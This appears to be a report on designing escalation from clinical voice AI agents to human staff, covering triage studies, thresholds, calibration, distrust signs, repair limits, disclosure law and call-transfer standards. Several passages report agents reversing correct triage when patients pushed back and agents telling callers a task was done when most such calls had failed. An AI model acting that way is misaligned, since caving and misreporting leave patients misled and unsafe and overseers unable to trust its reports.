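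The product's crisis banner, which links to a suicide hotline, appeared inconsistently. In one description, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 versions that gave only his symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal lab results. Lab results have no bearing on whether a suicidal patient needs a hotline, so this decision is well suited to a fixed rule.

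The 52% figure is less reliable than it looks. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same descriptions to six other models. On the four emergency descriptions, the models under-triaged, meaning they chose too low a level of urgency, in 17% of responses in the original exam-style format. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary patient messages and let the models answer freely, and fell to 21% when the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter. Every free-text error was advice to be seen the same day, which the scoring counted as the 24-to-48-hour level. The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results don't show how it would have done in the other formats.

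This criticism casts more doubt on the headline number than on the warning. Someone who has used a rescue inhaler four times without relief may not be safe waiting until the afternoon. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also report that 60% of the free-text answers made escalation depend on something the patient should check or report. An agent on a live call can ask about it and act on the answer. Asking how the caller is breathing now is much better than advising them to "go to the emergency department if your breathing gets worse".

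The output format also matters, because a phone agent must turn its assessment into a yes-or-no decision about handing over. Across all 60 descriptions, the models did best when they read natural patient messages and had to pick a category (84.4% correct, against 78.7% with free answers). But in a smaller experiment on a single asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers and in none of the 25 where it had to choose a letter. A hospital should therefore test its agent with the exact output format it will use.

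Results differ between products as well. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that a tool for physicians leaned towards caution. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. None of the studies it covers reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage. The lowest under-triage rate is probably due in part to a stricter definition, which counted only errors that could cause harm.

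*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the work of a voice agent because it tests whole conversations. The researchers gave ten language models the same instructions and 15 tools for tasks such as booking visits and requesting refills. Each model held 1,200 conversations with patients played by another language model. Two of the ten, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also scored all the conversations, including their own, and clinicians checked a sample of 75. The researchers work for Amazon, which sells patient-facing agents, though the models they tested included models from other companies.

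The share of conversations with adequate triage ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for Claude Opus 4.8. Even weak models reliably escalated obvious emergencies, but they did worse when a patient with a complicated history asked for something routine. An agent might update a patient's pharmacy without asking any clinical questions, even though the record mentioned suicidal thoughts and the patient's symptoms were getting worse. Models also tended to judge symptoms one at a time. The weakest sometimes made the right decision and then reversed it when the patient objected.

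A failed triage score doesn't necessarily mean the agent missed an emergency, because the score also covers how well it questioned the patient. The scoring models also graded more harshly than the clinicians, by about half a point on a five-point scale. The 32% and 88% are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how many callers would come to harm.

The simulated patients' personalities made a large difference to triage. It was worst with skeptical, stoic and terse patients, who gave little information or resisted advice. A follow-up call should identify patients like the stoic caller with heart failure who says "can't complain", so the agent needs to ask specific questions, such as how many pillows he sleeps on, rather than rely on a general "How are you feeling?"

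The size of a triage error matters as well as its frequency. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compares two triage systems, PLT and rPLT, on 10,030 patient encounters, using the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 (least urgent). PLT rated 67% of level 1 patients as less urgent than they were, but it put nearly all of those at level 2. rPLT underrated 85% of level 1 patients and put 45% of them at level 3, 4 or 5. If a phone line handed over everyone rated level 1 or 2, PLT would leave about 2% of level 1 patients with the agent, and rPLT would leave 45%. PLT would also hand over about two-thirds of level 3 patients, compared with half for rPLT.

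ChatGPT Health and the agents in PatientAgentBench worked with typed text, so their results may not carry over to voice. A bad phone line can turn "can't breathe" into "can breathe", and a caller may be too ill to finish a sentence. But a voice call also offers evidence that text lacks. For example, a phone system can check whether an asthma patient can speak in full sentences, provided that it analyzes the sound and not just a transcript. Vendors such as Hippocratic AI have published escalation rates from voice calls, but only for their own products.

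### Who or what raises the alarm

In the simplest design, the model that talks to the patient also decides when to hand over. It can ask follow-up questions and use all the information it has about the patient. The agents in PatientAgentBench worked this way, with an instruction to escalate urgent situations, and their failures show the design's weaknesses. A model that is completing a refill may never ask the question that would reveal the problem. A persuasive patient can also persuade it to reverse a correct decision, because the same model has to be both agreeable and firm.

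Better instructions help. Vatanparvar and colleagues wrote clinical screening and safety principles into the software around the model, and this version of their agent adequately handled nearly 99% of conversations on every measure, including triage. They used results from the same benchmark to decide what to fix, so the agent may do less well with patients unlike those in the test.

In a second design, a separate model monitors the conversation and rates the risk after every turn. Infinitus' *Introducing Clinical Escalations* describes a commercial product that does this using five severity levels, which the company aligned with a prioritization index that nurse call centers use. The model bases each rating on everything the caller has said so far, and once a call reaches the highest level it stays there. For example, if a patient mentions two hours of chest pain and then says "it's probably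 just heartburn", the call is still rated an emergency.

The monitoring model doesn't have to complete a refill or please the patient, so it should be less prone to the failures of the first design. But it can only judge what it receives, so it can miss breathlessness if the agent never asks about it or the speech recognizer writes down the wrong word. It may also miss the same problems as the talking model, especially if both come from the same developer. And because the highest level is never lowered, one misheard word can send a healthy caller to a nurse.

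Infinitus aims to catch at least 95% of the most urgent cases and classify them within two seconds. It also claims that at one customer the product caught every emergency without over-triaging. The company doesn't say how many calls there were or how anyone checked for missed emergencies, so the claim is weak evidence.

The third design uses fixed rules that bypass the language model. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Healink, a text-based system that answers patients' questions after they leave hospital. A router checks each message first. If it finds a hard-coded sign of danger, such as chest pain, severe bleeding, a severe allergic reaction or suicidal thoughts, it sends the patient straight to a clinician without a reply from the language model. The system also escalates if the model takes too long to respond.

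Guan and colleagues argue that safety instructions in a prompt are fragile, because the model has to interpret them and may put other instructions first. A fixed rule gives the same result every time, and an auditor can read it. This is a strong argument for using fixed rules to handle red flags, although the Amazon results suggest that good instructions achieve more than Guan and colleagues allow. Their paper evaluates the quality of Healink's answers but doesn't report testing how many emergencies the router catches, so only their reasoning supports this part of the system.

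Rules miss cases their authors didn't foresee. A rule that looks for "chest pain" will not catch "there's an elephant sitting on me", and a crude one will fire when a patient says "no chest pain" or describes a heart attack from ten years ago. Rules also handle vague combinations of symptoms poorly. Healink's router sends administrative requests to non-clinical handlers, which is risky because the models in PatientAgentBench most often overlooked urgency in those requests.

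Two of Healink's other rules would need changing before use on a phone line. The router ends the session if a message is empty, but the equivalent on the phone is silence, and a silent caller may have collapsed. Another component ends the session if a patient's symptoms don't fit the known diagnosis, since the mismatch may mean someone else is using the account. But a patient who went home after a hip operation and now has a swollen calf also has a symptom that doesn't fit, and needs a clinician.

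A hospital can combine the designs so that any one of them can trigger a handover. Fixed rules would cover the red flags, a monitoring model would track risk that builds up, and the talking model would ask the screening questions. If two detectors each miss 10% of urgent calls for unrelated reasons, together they miss only 1%. The gain disappears if both miss the same calls, for example because they rely on the same faulty transcript. Combining detectors also increases false alarms. Two that each wrongly flag 3% of ordinary calls will together flag nearly 6% if their errors are unrelated.

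### Setting the threshold

A model that estimates the probability that a call needs a human still requires a cut-off for handing over, and the right cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose an unneeded handover causes a loss of 1 unit, mostly in staff time, and a missed escalation causes a loss of 500. If handing over a call that needs a human averts 80% of the loss from missing it, each needed handover saves 400 units.

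Let *p* be the probability that a caller needs a human. If the agent hands over, it has a probability *p* of saving 400 units and a probability 1 − *p* of wasting 1. Handing over is therefore worthwhile when

400 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

This works out at *p* > 1/401, or about 0.25%, so the service should accept up to 400 unneeded handovers to catch one caller who needs help. The agent should therefore escalate even when it is more than 99% sure that nothing is wrong, which is a lower threshold than many people would expect.

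The threshold depends on how well humans respond to handovers. Suppose the "human" is a shared inbox, and a message there averts only 10% of the harm. A needed handover then saves 50 units, and the threshold rises to about 2%. Under the formula, the agent should now hand over less often because handovers achieve so little, but the better remedy is to have someone answer them, which the 2014 chemotherapy trial lacked.

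The threshold for sending an ambulance should also be higher than the threshold for transferring a caller to a nurse, because an unneeded ambulance uses far more resources than an unneeded conversation with a nurse. A caller with a 1% chance of a serious problem should speak to a nurse, who can then decide whether to send an ambulance.

The figure of 500 is a judgment about how bad it is to miss someone, so it can't be derived from call data. The service's medical and nursing leads should set it together with patients and review it after any serious incident. The manager of the nurse line should estimate the burden of an unneeded call, which depends on how busy the nurses are. An outside check is also useful. In Philadelphia, senior clinicians who had not designed the postpartum agent reviewed its content and looked for risks. The vendor can advise on what its software can detect, but it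 shouldn't choose the threshold if its contract rewards it for handling calls without a human.

### Why stated confidence needs calibration

A threshold of 0.25% is useful only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that among calls it rates as having a 1% chance of needing a human, about one in a hundred does. A language model's stated confidence may have little to do with how often it is right.

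*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of 1,665 responses, and in all 23 cases where they rated an emergency as less urgent than it was. A rule that handed patients over only when the chatbot reported being unsure would have missed all 23.

Newer models may be better at this. *ELICITED* (2026) tested whether models report lower confidence when they make a severe triage error, meaning that they place a patient from the two most urgent levels in the two least urgent. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 did. Their lower confidence is a useful warning sign, but it is not a probability. It can't show whether a caller's risk is 0.1% or 1%, and the threshold lies between the two.

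To calibrate a model, the hospital needs a set of calls that clinicians have reviewed, including calls that the agent closed on its own. It sorts the calls by the model's score and counts how many in each band needed a human. If 2% of the calls scored as "very low risk" needed one, that risk is high enough that the agent should hand over calls in that band at that hospital. The set must be large because few calls with a risk near the threshold need a human. Among 4,000 calls with a true risk of 0.25%, only about ten would.

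The work has to be repeated whenever the model or its instructions change. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that a model's stated confidence depends partly on the wording of the prompt. Until a hospital has done this work, it is safer to use the model's confidence only to add handovers and never to cancel one that a rule has triggered.

### Ten thousand calls a day

Even a good agent raises mostly false alarms when few callers need a human. Suppose a line takes 10,000 calls a day and 100 of them (1%) need a human. An agent with 95% sensitivity correctly hands over 95 of those 100. If its specificity is 97%, it also hands over 297 of the other 9,900 unnecessarily.

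| | Needed a human | Did not need a human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handed over | 95 | 297 | 392 |
| Kept by the agent | 5 | 9,603 | 9,608 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The agent transferred 95 of the 100 callers who needed help and spared the nurses more than 9,600 calls, but only 24% of its 392 transfers were needed. Nurses may conclude that the agent is bad at its job because most of the calls they receive from it don't require them. At seven minutes each, the average length of a nurse's call in the 2017 chemotherapy trial, the unneeded transfers would take up about 35 hours of nursing time a day.

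Test results can hide this problem if the test contains too many emergencies. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of care 89% of the time, but half of the 50 cases were emergencies. With that mix, 97% of the transfers made by an agent with 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity would be needed. On the line with 10,000 calls, only 24% of the same agent's transfers would be needed. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the agent in the table is right about 97% of calls, while one that never transferred anybody would be right about 99%.

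The 0.25% threshold is a better test. The average caller on this line has a 1% chance of needing a human, so if the agent couldn't tell callers apart, the threshold would justify sending everyone to a person. The agent is useful because it lowers the risk among the calls it keeps, of which only 5 in 9,608, or about 0.05%, needed a human.

Those five missed callers still account for most of the avoidable cost. Handing them over would have saved 400 units each, or 2,000 in total, against 297 for all the unneeded transfers. If a more cautious setting caught three of the five, it would be worth using even if it added up to 1,200 unneeded transfers a day. But that many extra calls would overwhelm a nurse line staffed for 392, and patients with chest pain would wait behind people with questions about parking. An unneeded handover would then cost much more than 1 unit, and the hospital would have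 to add nurses before it could safely lower the threshold.

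## When the patient asks for a person or stops trusting the agent

Some patients want a person or stop trusting the agent without having said anything that meets a clinical trigger. A patient who has stopped trusting the agent may leave out a symptom or hang up before the agent asks an important question. In PatientAgentBench, triage was worst for skeptical, stoic and terse patients, so agents may perform worst with the patients most likely to distrust them.

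### Signs of lost trust

Patients show distrust in several ways, and most of the signs have innocent explanations too.

| Sign | Can software detect it? | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I talk to a person?" or pressing 0 | Yes, if it recognizes the words or the key | Nothing that changes the response |
| "Are you a robot?" | Yes | Curiosity, or fear of a scam |
| Repeated corrections | Mostly, by counting them | A bad line or an unfamiliar accent |
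| Hanging up | Yes, but not the reason | A dropped call, or a patient who has heard enough |
| Silence | Yes, but not the reason | Poor hearing, confusion or collapse |
| Short answers | It can count the words | The normal way to answer questions by phone |
| An irritated or strained voice | Unreliably | Pain, tiredness or breathlessness |

It can be hard to tell why a patient hung up. *Development and Evaluation of a Surveillance System for Follow-Up After Colorectal Polypectomy* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of automated calls that told 105 patients in China when they should have their next colonoscopy. A hundred patients answered, but 33 of those calls ended within 14 seconds, too soon for the patient to hear the explanation. Some of these patients may have distrusted a recorded voice, but others may already have known what the call was about, because the system had also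 sent everyone a text message.

Patients can also reject an agent because of the language it speaks. In the focus group described in *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*, one participant said of automated calls in English, "I just put the phone down." A hospital that logs such a call as "patient declined" mistakes a language barrier for a refusal.

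When a patient asks "Are you a robot?", the agent should say yes and offer a person, because a patient who finds out after the call has good reason to doubt everything else the agent told them. In Invoca's *B2C Buyer Experience* (2026), a vendor's survey, 43% of US healthcare consumers said that they had at some point realized only afterwards that they had been dealing with AI. The other 57% include people who weren't sure and perhaps some who had never dealt with AI, so the survey doesn't establish Invoca's conclusion that most people can't reliably tell the difference.

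### Detecting frustration from the voice

Most voice agents pass only a transcript to the language model, so the model never receives the patient's tone. *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) studied how much information this loses, using real calls to eye patients by an agent from Ufonia, a British company where most of the researchers work. About 59% of the patients' turns were only one or two words long. Two patients gave the same reply, "Some of the time", to similar questions, but people who listened to the recordings judged one frustrated and the other not.

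The researchers gave five language models individual replies from 30 calls and asked whether the patient was frustrated. Working from transcripts, each model caught only 3 or 4 of the 39 frustrated one-word replies. On the six calls that three human listeners labelled, all three agreed on 75% of one-word replies, almost as often as on replies of eleven words or more (79%).

The recording helped some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the 39 when instructed to attend to how the patient spoke, but only 4 with the general instructions used for the transcript. Across all replies, two Gemini 2.5 models gained 3 percentage points from audio, with an interval from a 1-point loss to a 7.5-point gain. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash and two small open models did worse with audio than with text. A classifier trained on the clinical calls matched the best model overall, but caught none of the 18 frustrated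 one-word replies in the 24 calls that the researchers added later.

The researchers chose calls that were likely to contain frustration, so these figures don't show how common it is. They may also understate what a deployed agent could do, because the models received each reply on its own while the human listeners could hear the surrounding conversation.

Software also has trouble judging frustration after the call. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a language-model agent that questions distressed customers and routes them to the right team. The agent's handoff decisions scored above 90% on both precision and recall. Automated ratings of its conversations matched human ratings 76–92% of the time on objective points, but only about 60% on empathy and frustration.

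Vendors make larger claims. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, say that Hippocratic AI's agent changes its manner when the patient's speech shows hesitation or signs of distress. Their main test of its emotional skills uses written dialogue, so it doesn't test whether the agent can detect distress in a voice.

Reacting to tone can also favor angry callers. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen voice agents on simulated calls to an electricity company. The agents transferred 7.6% of angry callers to a human and 4.1% of calm ones, although no task required a transfer and the researchers hadn't told the angry callers to ask for one. The two groups had different tasks, so anger may not explain the whole gap. If clinical agents behave the same way, a calm patient will be less likely to reach a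 nurse than an angry patient who is served just as badly.

Tone is therefore a reasonable basis for offering a patient a human. If the agent wrongly guesses that the patient is annoyed, the patient says no and has lost five seconds. But tone is a poor basis for deciding who gets a human, and the agent should never give a request for a person less weight because the patient sounds calm.

### Repairing an error or handing over

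An agent that mishears a patient can apologize and try again, which is called repair, or pass the call to a human. A good repair addresses the likely cause. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a component that asks about the detail in doubt, such as the name of a medicine or its dose, where a simpler system would say "please repeat that". They report an error rate of 2.0% for misunderstandings on real calls, compared with 16.3% for the commercial speech recognizer they used before. A second component checks each one-word reply against words that sound similar, such as "no" and "now" or "five" and "fine". It cut errors on those replies from 2.4% to 0.2% and added a tenth of a second of delay. All these figures come from the company.

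Sometimes the best way to fix a failing call is to ask the patient to turn off the television, since repeating a question while it is on is unlikely to help. In simulations by Meyer and colleagues, agents completed 38.7% of calls with a quiet background and 41.4% with street noise, but only 8.6% with a television on. Some agents treated the broadcast as the caller's speech and answered it.

Little is known about how patients' trust responds to a clinical voice agent's errors and its attempts to repair them. A search found no experiments that varied how the agent responds to its own errors or counted how many failed repairs patients will tolerate. The argument for handing over early therefore has to rest on the pattern of the errors themselves.

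Suppose an agent understands 90% of callers 98% of the time, but understands the other 10%, whose accents the recognizer handles badly, only 60% of the time. Across all callers, the first attempt at a question fails 5.8% of the time. The second attempt fails about 28% of the time, rather than the 5.8% expected if failures were random, because about 69% of the callers whose first attempt failed are in the badly served group. The third attempt fails 39% of the time, and by then nearly all the remaining callers are in that group. Each further request to repeat an answer therefore goes mostly to the callers for whom it is least likely to work.

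Telling a patient something wrong is more serious than mishearing them. If the agent states the wrong dose or reads out another patient's appointment, a correction from the same agent isn't enough, because the patient can't know whether its other statements were wrong too. A human should correct the error and check what else the agent said during the call.

A smooth apology may even do harm if it restores trust that the agent hasn't earned. In the electricity study, the simulated callers believed they had got what they wanted on 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those (54%) had failed. The callers had heard the agent say the task was done and couldn't check. A patient who sounds satisfied may be mistaken for the same reason, so the agent should confirm the booking or refill in the hospital's system before it apologizes and moves on.

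### One repair, then an offer

A service could let the agent try to repair only one misunderstanding per call. After the first, the agent would apologize briefly, say what it heard and ask a narrower question, with a keypad option if the answer is a number or a yes or no. After a second misunderstanding anywhere in the call, it would offer to transfer the patient to a human and say how long the wait is.

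The limit should apply to the whole call because a per-question limit can miss a call that is going badly throughout. The Australian atrial fibrillation system moves on after two attempts at a question. If the agent mishears a patient once on each of six questions, the call never reaches that limit, though few people would still trust the agent by then.

In some cases, the agent should not try to repair the conversation first. If a patient asks for a person, the agent should offer one at once, and cases of wrong medical information should go straight to a human. The agent should still treat an unclear answer about a red flag as a possible yes, even if the patient says they want to continue. If a patient hangs up or falls silent partway through a clinical call, the system should create a task for a staff member to phone them, with the unanswered questions attached.

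Limiting the agent to one repair is a judgment that a hospital can check against its own calls. If the second attempt succeeds 95% of the time for every group of patients, two repairs may be fine. If it succeeds only 70% of the time, one is more than enough.

### Whether to honor every request at once

Patients are entitled to decide who they discuss their health with. Transferring them when they ask may also be safer, because someone who asks for a person may have a symptom that they are embarrassed to describe to a machine or can't put into words. Sachin Jain, who runs the insurer SCAN Health Plan, told KFF Health News that a receptionist who knows the patients may notice subtle cues and tell the doctor that a caller needs to be seen that day. If an agent keeps asking "What is this about?" before it will transfer the call, the patients with the least energy to argue are the most likely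 to give up.

The objection is that a human who takes one of these calls is unavailable to other callers. On the line with 10,000 calls a day, the agent hands over 392 for clinical reasons. If 5% of callers ask for a person, staff get up to 500 more calls, and a patient with chest pain may wait behind several people with questions about parking. Staff may have no spare time for the extra calls. A nurse at a Kaiser Permanente call center told KFF Health News that the center expects her to take call after call from an open queue for her whole shift.

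This is a strong objection to a single queue that staff answer in order of arrival, but a service can accept every request without using such a queue. When a patient asks for a person, the agent can queue them immediately and tell them the wait is about 12 minutes. They can hold, ask for a callback by a stated time or carry on with the agent while they wait. The agent then asks only whether they have a new or worsening symptom. Patients who say yes move to the clinical queue, ahead of routine calls, and those who decline to answer keep their place. Requests about parking go to a clerk.

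Some callers will choose to stay with the agent once they know the wait, which eases the load on staff without refusing anyone. But a stated wait of 50 minutes is close to a refusal, and putting urgent callers first doesn't help someone whose urgency nobody has recognized. Both problems depend on how many people the service employs to answer calls, and making it harder to ask for a human would only hide them.

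In *Patients Trust Their Doctor’s AI Agents 3x More Than Public AI* (2026), a survey by Salesforce, which sells AI agents, 89% of respondents called a clear "escalate to human" option essential for trusting AI with administrative support, and 90% expected the same for medical support. People can call an option essential without planning to use it, so these figures are weak evidence of how many callers would ask for a person. Patients may even be more willing to stay with an agent if they know they can switch to a person, but the survey didn't test that.

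### What patients prefer

Patients often like automation, particularly for simple tasks. After the automated messages and calls about colonoscopies, nurses phoned the same patients and asked which follow-up they preferred. Of the 88 who took part, 72 (82%) chose the automated system, 13 (15%) chose calls from a nurse, and 3 wanted no follow-up. Being asked by a nurse would, if anything, have made it harder to choose the automated system.

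The odds of accepting automated follow-up were about 18 times as high among patients under 55 as among older patients. Because this is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities, if 60% of older patients accepted, for example, about 96% of younger ones would. The estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.2 to 141. According to Wu and colleagues, older patients wanted to ask a nurse about things they didn't understand, such as why they needed another colonoscopy, while younger ones found a text message more convenient.

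The system in that study only delivered a message and couldn't hold a conversation, so its popularity doesn't show that patients would want an agent to ask about their symptoms. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* is closer to that situation. After cataract surgery, patients received calls from an automated assistant, Dora-NL1, and rated how likely they were to recommend the calls. The mean was 7.6 out of 10 after the first week's call and 7.4 after the fourth week's. Although the mean changed little, opinions became more divided. The share of patients who gave 9 or 10 rose from 32% to 39%, and the share who gave 6 or less rose from 19% to 26%. Patients rated the calls highly for ease of use (3.94 on average) but gave them only 2.46 for being equivalent to seeing a clinician in person.

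*Application of Narrative and AI-Assisted Follow-Up After Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision*, a randomized trial, found a similar split. Average satisfaction was the same with AI-assisted and conventional follow-up, but scores varied more in the AI group, where some patients were clearly dissatisfied. A hospital that looks only at the average would miss that the type of follow-up matters a good deal to some patients.

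The stakes seem to affect preferences as well. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, patients discussing consent for surgery said they would rather get less accurate information from a doctor than more accurate information from an AI alone. Yet in the survey *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, respondents were satisfied in 85% of their ratings of AI-drafted replies, compared with 76% for replies written by humans.

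 This was a written exchange that respondents could read at their own pace, so it may not carry over to a live call.

Age and task are not enough to predict what an individual patient wants. A service can ask once, at the end of the first call, whether the patient would like a person next time, and store the answer where the agent will check it before dialing.

### Patients whom speech recognition serves worse

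Speech recognizers make more errors with some patients than with others, which an average error rate doesn't show. The usual measure is the word error rate, roughly the share of words the recognizer gets wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues report 7.8% for Hippocratic AI's recognizer on medical speech, compared with 15.7% for a leading commercial one. An average of 7.8% could mean 6% for nine patients in ten and 24% for the tenth. The company doesn't break these rates down by accent or speech impairment, and a search found no independent breakdown for clinical voice agents.

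When a patient has an accent or dialect unfamiliar to the agent, the main danger is that the agent mishears a word as another plausible one. The agent should read back medicines, doses and dates, let the patient enter numbers on the keypad, and hand the call to a person after one failed attempt to clear up a misunderstanding. The staff member who takes the call can then record that the patient's future calls should go to a person first.

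Speech impairments need more care because they can be either an old condition or a new emergency. A patient who has slurred their words since a stroke five years ago needs either an agent that waits longer for them to finish speaking, or a person or text service from the start. If the record mentions no impairment, slurred speech could be a sign of a stroke happening now, and the agent should treat it as a red flag. Mukherjee and colleagues say their system has a component for understanding slurred speech, but give no error rate for it.

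Patients with hearing loss may mishear the agent's questions even when the speech recognizer works perfectly. One sign is a confident answer that doesn't fit the question. Patients in Dora-NL1 gave audibility a good average score of 3.97, but people who can't hear on the phone may never have completed the questionnaire. Transferring patients with hearing loss to a nurse on the same phone line may not help. They need a text-based route, a captioned or relayed call, or an in-person appointment.

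A patient with limited English needs a human who speaks their language or an interpreter, unless the hospital has tested the agent in that language. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that general-purpose speech recognizers often get more than 30% of words wrong in Arabic medicine names and can transcribe the Spanish "sí" as the letter C. Their own agent can change language during a call. In one case, it opened in English, the patient replied in Spanish that they spoke no English, and the agent completed the call in Spanish.

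An agent that speaks the patient's language well may suit some people better than an interpreter. The Turkish-speaking focus group saw it as a way to discuss their health in private, without relatives or interpreters listening. Members also worried about scams and wanted strong checks that a call was genuine. The agent should therefore speak Turkish from its first sentence and give the patient a way to verify the caller. The person who takes over the call also has to speak Turkish or have an interpreter ready, because a patient transferred to a nurse who speaks only English would face the language barrier again.

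### The law on disclosure and access to a human

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), known as AB 3030, covers health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices, including group practices, that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health status. It doesn't list insurers. On an audio call, the provider must say aloud at the start and end that AI generated the communication. The provider must also give clear instructions for contacting a human, who can be a clinician, an employee or another appropriate person. The Medical Board of California (2026) was still drawing attention to these duties in August.

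AB 3030 doesn't require a live transfer. An agent that reads out an office phone number may comply even if nobody answers that number until Monday, so the rule of one repair and then an offer goes further than the law. A patient who hangs up or moves to a nurse may also never hear the required closing disclaimer. The law's text doesn't mention transfers, so the cautious course is to give the closing disclaimer just before the agent leaves the call.

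The first of two main exemptions covers communications that a licensed or certified human provider has read and reviewed. A live call could only be reviewed afterwards. The law doesn't specify when the review has to happen, but a review the next day wouldn't help a patient who didn't know they were talking to a machine.

The second exemption covers administrative matters such as scheduling and billing. It is less useful than it looks, because patients mention at least one symptom in 2.74% of Hippocratic AI's scheduling calls, according to Mukherjee and colleagues. Once the agent starts discussing the symptom, the call may fall under the law, and by then it is too late to give a disclaimer at the start. Giving the disclaimer on every call avoids this problem and takes a few seconds.

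A more restrictive California bill came before a legislative committee in April 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026) analysis, the bill would stop the same kinds of provider from using AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgment. AI could still handle communication that doesn't involve such judgment. An agent could probably still book a visit, but it probably could not decide whether a caller's chest pain can wait until morning. California hospitals need to check whether the bill became law, and in what form, before they let an agent make that kind of decision. Hospitals elsewhere face other rules, including the human-oversight duties in the EU's AI Act.

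## Choosing between warm transfer, cold transfer, callback and emergency services

When a caller needs a person, the agent can transfer the call, promise a callback or tell the patient to dial the emergency number. Telephone standards describe in detail how transfers work and fail. There is less evidence on which kind of transfer serves patients best, and it comes mainly from smoking quitlines and mental health clinics, where humans rather than AI agents handed patients over.

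### Acceptance and context

The labels "warm" and "cold" cover both whether a human has agreed to take the call and whether that human knows what the patient has already said, though either can be true without the other.

| | Context passed on | No context passed on |
|---|---|---|
| **A human has accepted the call** | Warm transfer: a nurse knows about the patient's chest pressure and has agreed to speak to him | Acceptance only: a nurse picks up, and the patient starts again from the beginning |
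| **No human has accepted the call** | Queue transfer with a summary: the patient waits, and whoever answers will see what he told the agent | Cold transfer: the patient waits, and nobody knows why he is calling |

When a patient is transferred to a queue with a written summary, the summary can't help him until somebody reads it. If he faints after four minutes in the queue, he is no better off than after a cold transfer. This kind of transfer is easily mistaken for a warm one because the nurse who eventually answers is well informed.

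If a service can guarantee only acceptance or context on urgent calls, it should guarantee acceptance. A nurse with no context can ask "What's wrong?" and learn the most important facts in ten seconds. Context may matter more on a billing call, because the caller can safely wait but will be annoyed at having to explain the same bill repeatedly.

The context can also get lost during a transfer. Microsoft documents a field in its call software that sends data with a transferred call, but the data may not get through the gateways between phone systems, and the sending application cannot detect whether it arrived. It is safer to save the summary in a system the nurse already uses and record whether she opened it.

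### What the telephone standards provide

Most internet phone systems use the Session Initiation Protocol, or SIP, to set up and end calls. *Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Call Control* (Sparks, Johnston and Petrie, 2009) describes the recommended ways to transfer a SIP call. In a basic transfer, the agent puts the patient on hold and asks the equipment at the patient's end to call the nurse. If the patient has an ordinary phone, that equipment is a gateway between the phone network and the internet. The gateway calls the nurse and reports the result to the agent. The agent leaves if the call goes through, or takes the patient off hold and continues the conversation if the nurse's line is busy.

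The agent can also hang up as soon as the gateway accepts the transfer request, which Sparks and colleagues call an unattended or blind transfer. This is the simplest method, but if the nurse doesn't answer, the agent is no longer on the call to help.

In an attended transfer, the agent puts the patient on hold, calls the nurse and tells her about the patient. It then asks the gateway to put the patient on that call in the agent's place. A simpler version ends the agent's call to the nurse and then rings her again with the patient, so another caller could reach her in between.

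VoiceXML is a language for programming automated phone lines. Version 2.1, which the web standards body W3C published in 2007, has its own names for three types of transfer. A blind transfer sends the caller on without waiting for the outcome. A consultation transfer waits for an answer and returns the caller to the application if the line is busy or nobody picks up. In a bridge transfer, the application stays attached to the original call, according to Dialogic's developer guide.

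The name "consultation" is misleading, because the application connects the patient and leaves the call as soon as the nurse answers, without consulting her. A hospital that asks for consultation transfers may therefore get a reliable connection to a nurse who doesn't know why the patient is calling. Nuance's *Consultation transfers* also describes an older option, the conditional transfer, which waits only until the nurse's phone starts ringing, so the transfer goes through even if she is away from her desk.

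A transfer that the phone system reports as successful may not have reached a human. In SIP, the reply "202 Accepted" means only that the equipment has accepted the request to attempt the transfer. A later success message means that something answered, possibly voicemail. A hospital that counts these messages as escalations will overstate how many patients spoke to a human.

Newer voice agents may not use VoiceXML or its terms, but their buyers face the same choices. Buyers should ask the vendor whether the agent can speak to the nurse before the patient joins, and whether the patient returns to the agent if nobody answers. W3C's VoiceXML standard lets a phone platform support any combination of the three transfer types, so a vendor's claim to follow it doesn't answer either question.

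### A warm transfer, step by step

The man with heart failure from the first example tells the agent that he becomes breathless when he lies down. He is comfortable sitting up, so the agent decides to transfer him to a heart-failure nurse.

The agent tells the patient that a nurse should hear about his breathing and that it will stay on the line until she answers. It also checks his phone number in case the line drops. If it just plays music, he may think the call has failed and hang up. The agent should keep listening while he waits, because on an ordinary hold it couldn't hear him getting worse. If he refuses the transfer, the agent assigns a nurse to phone him.

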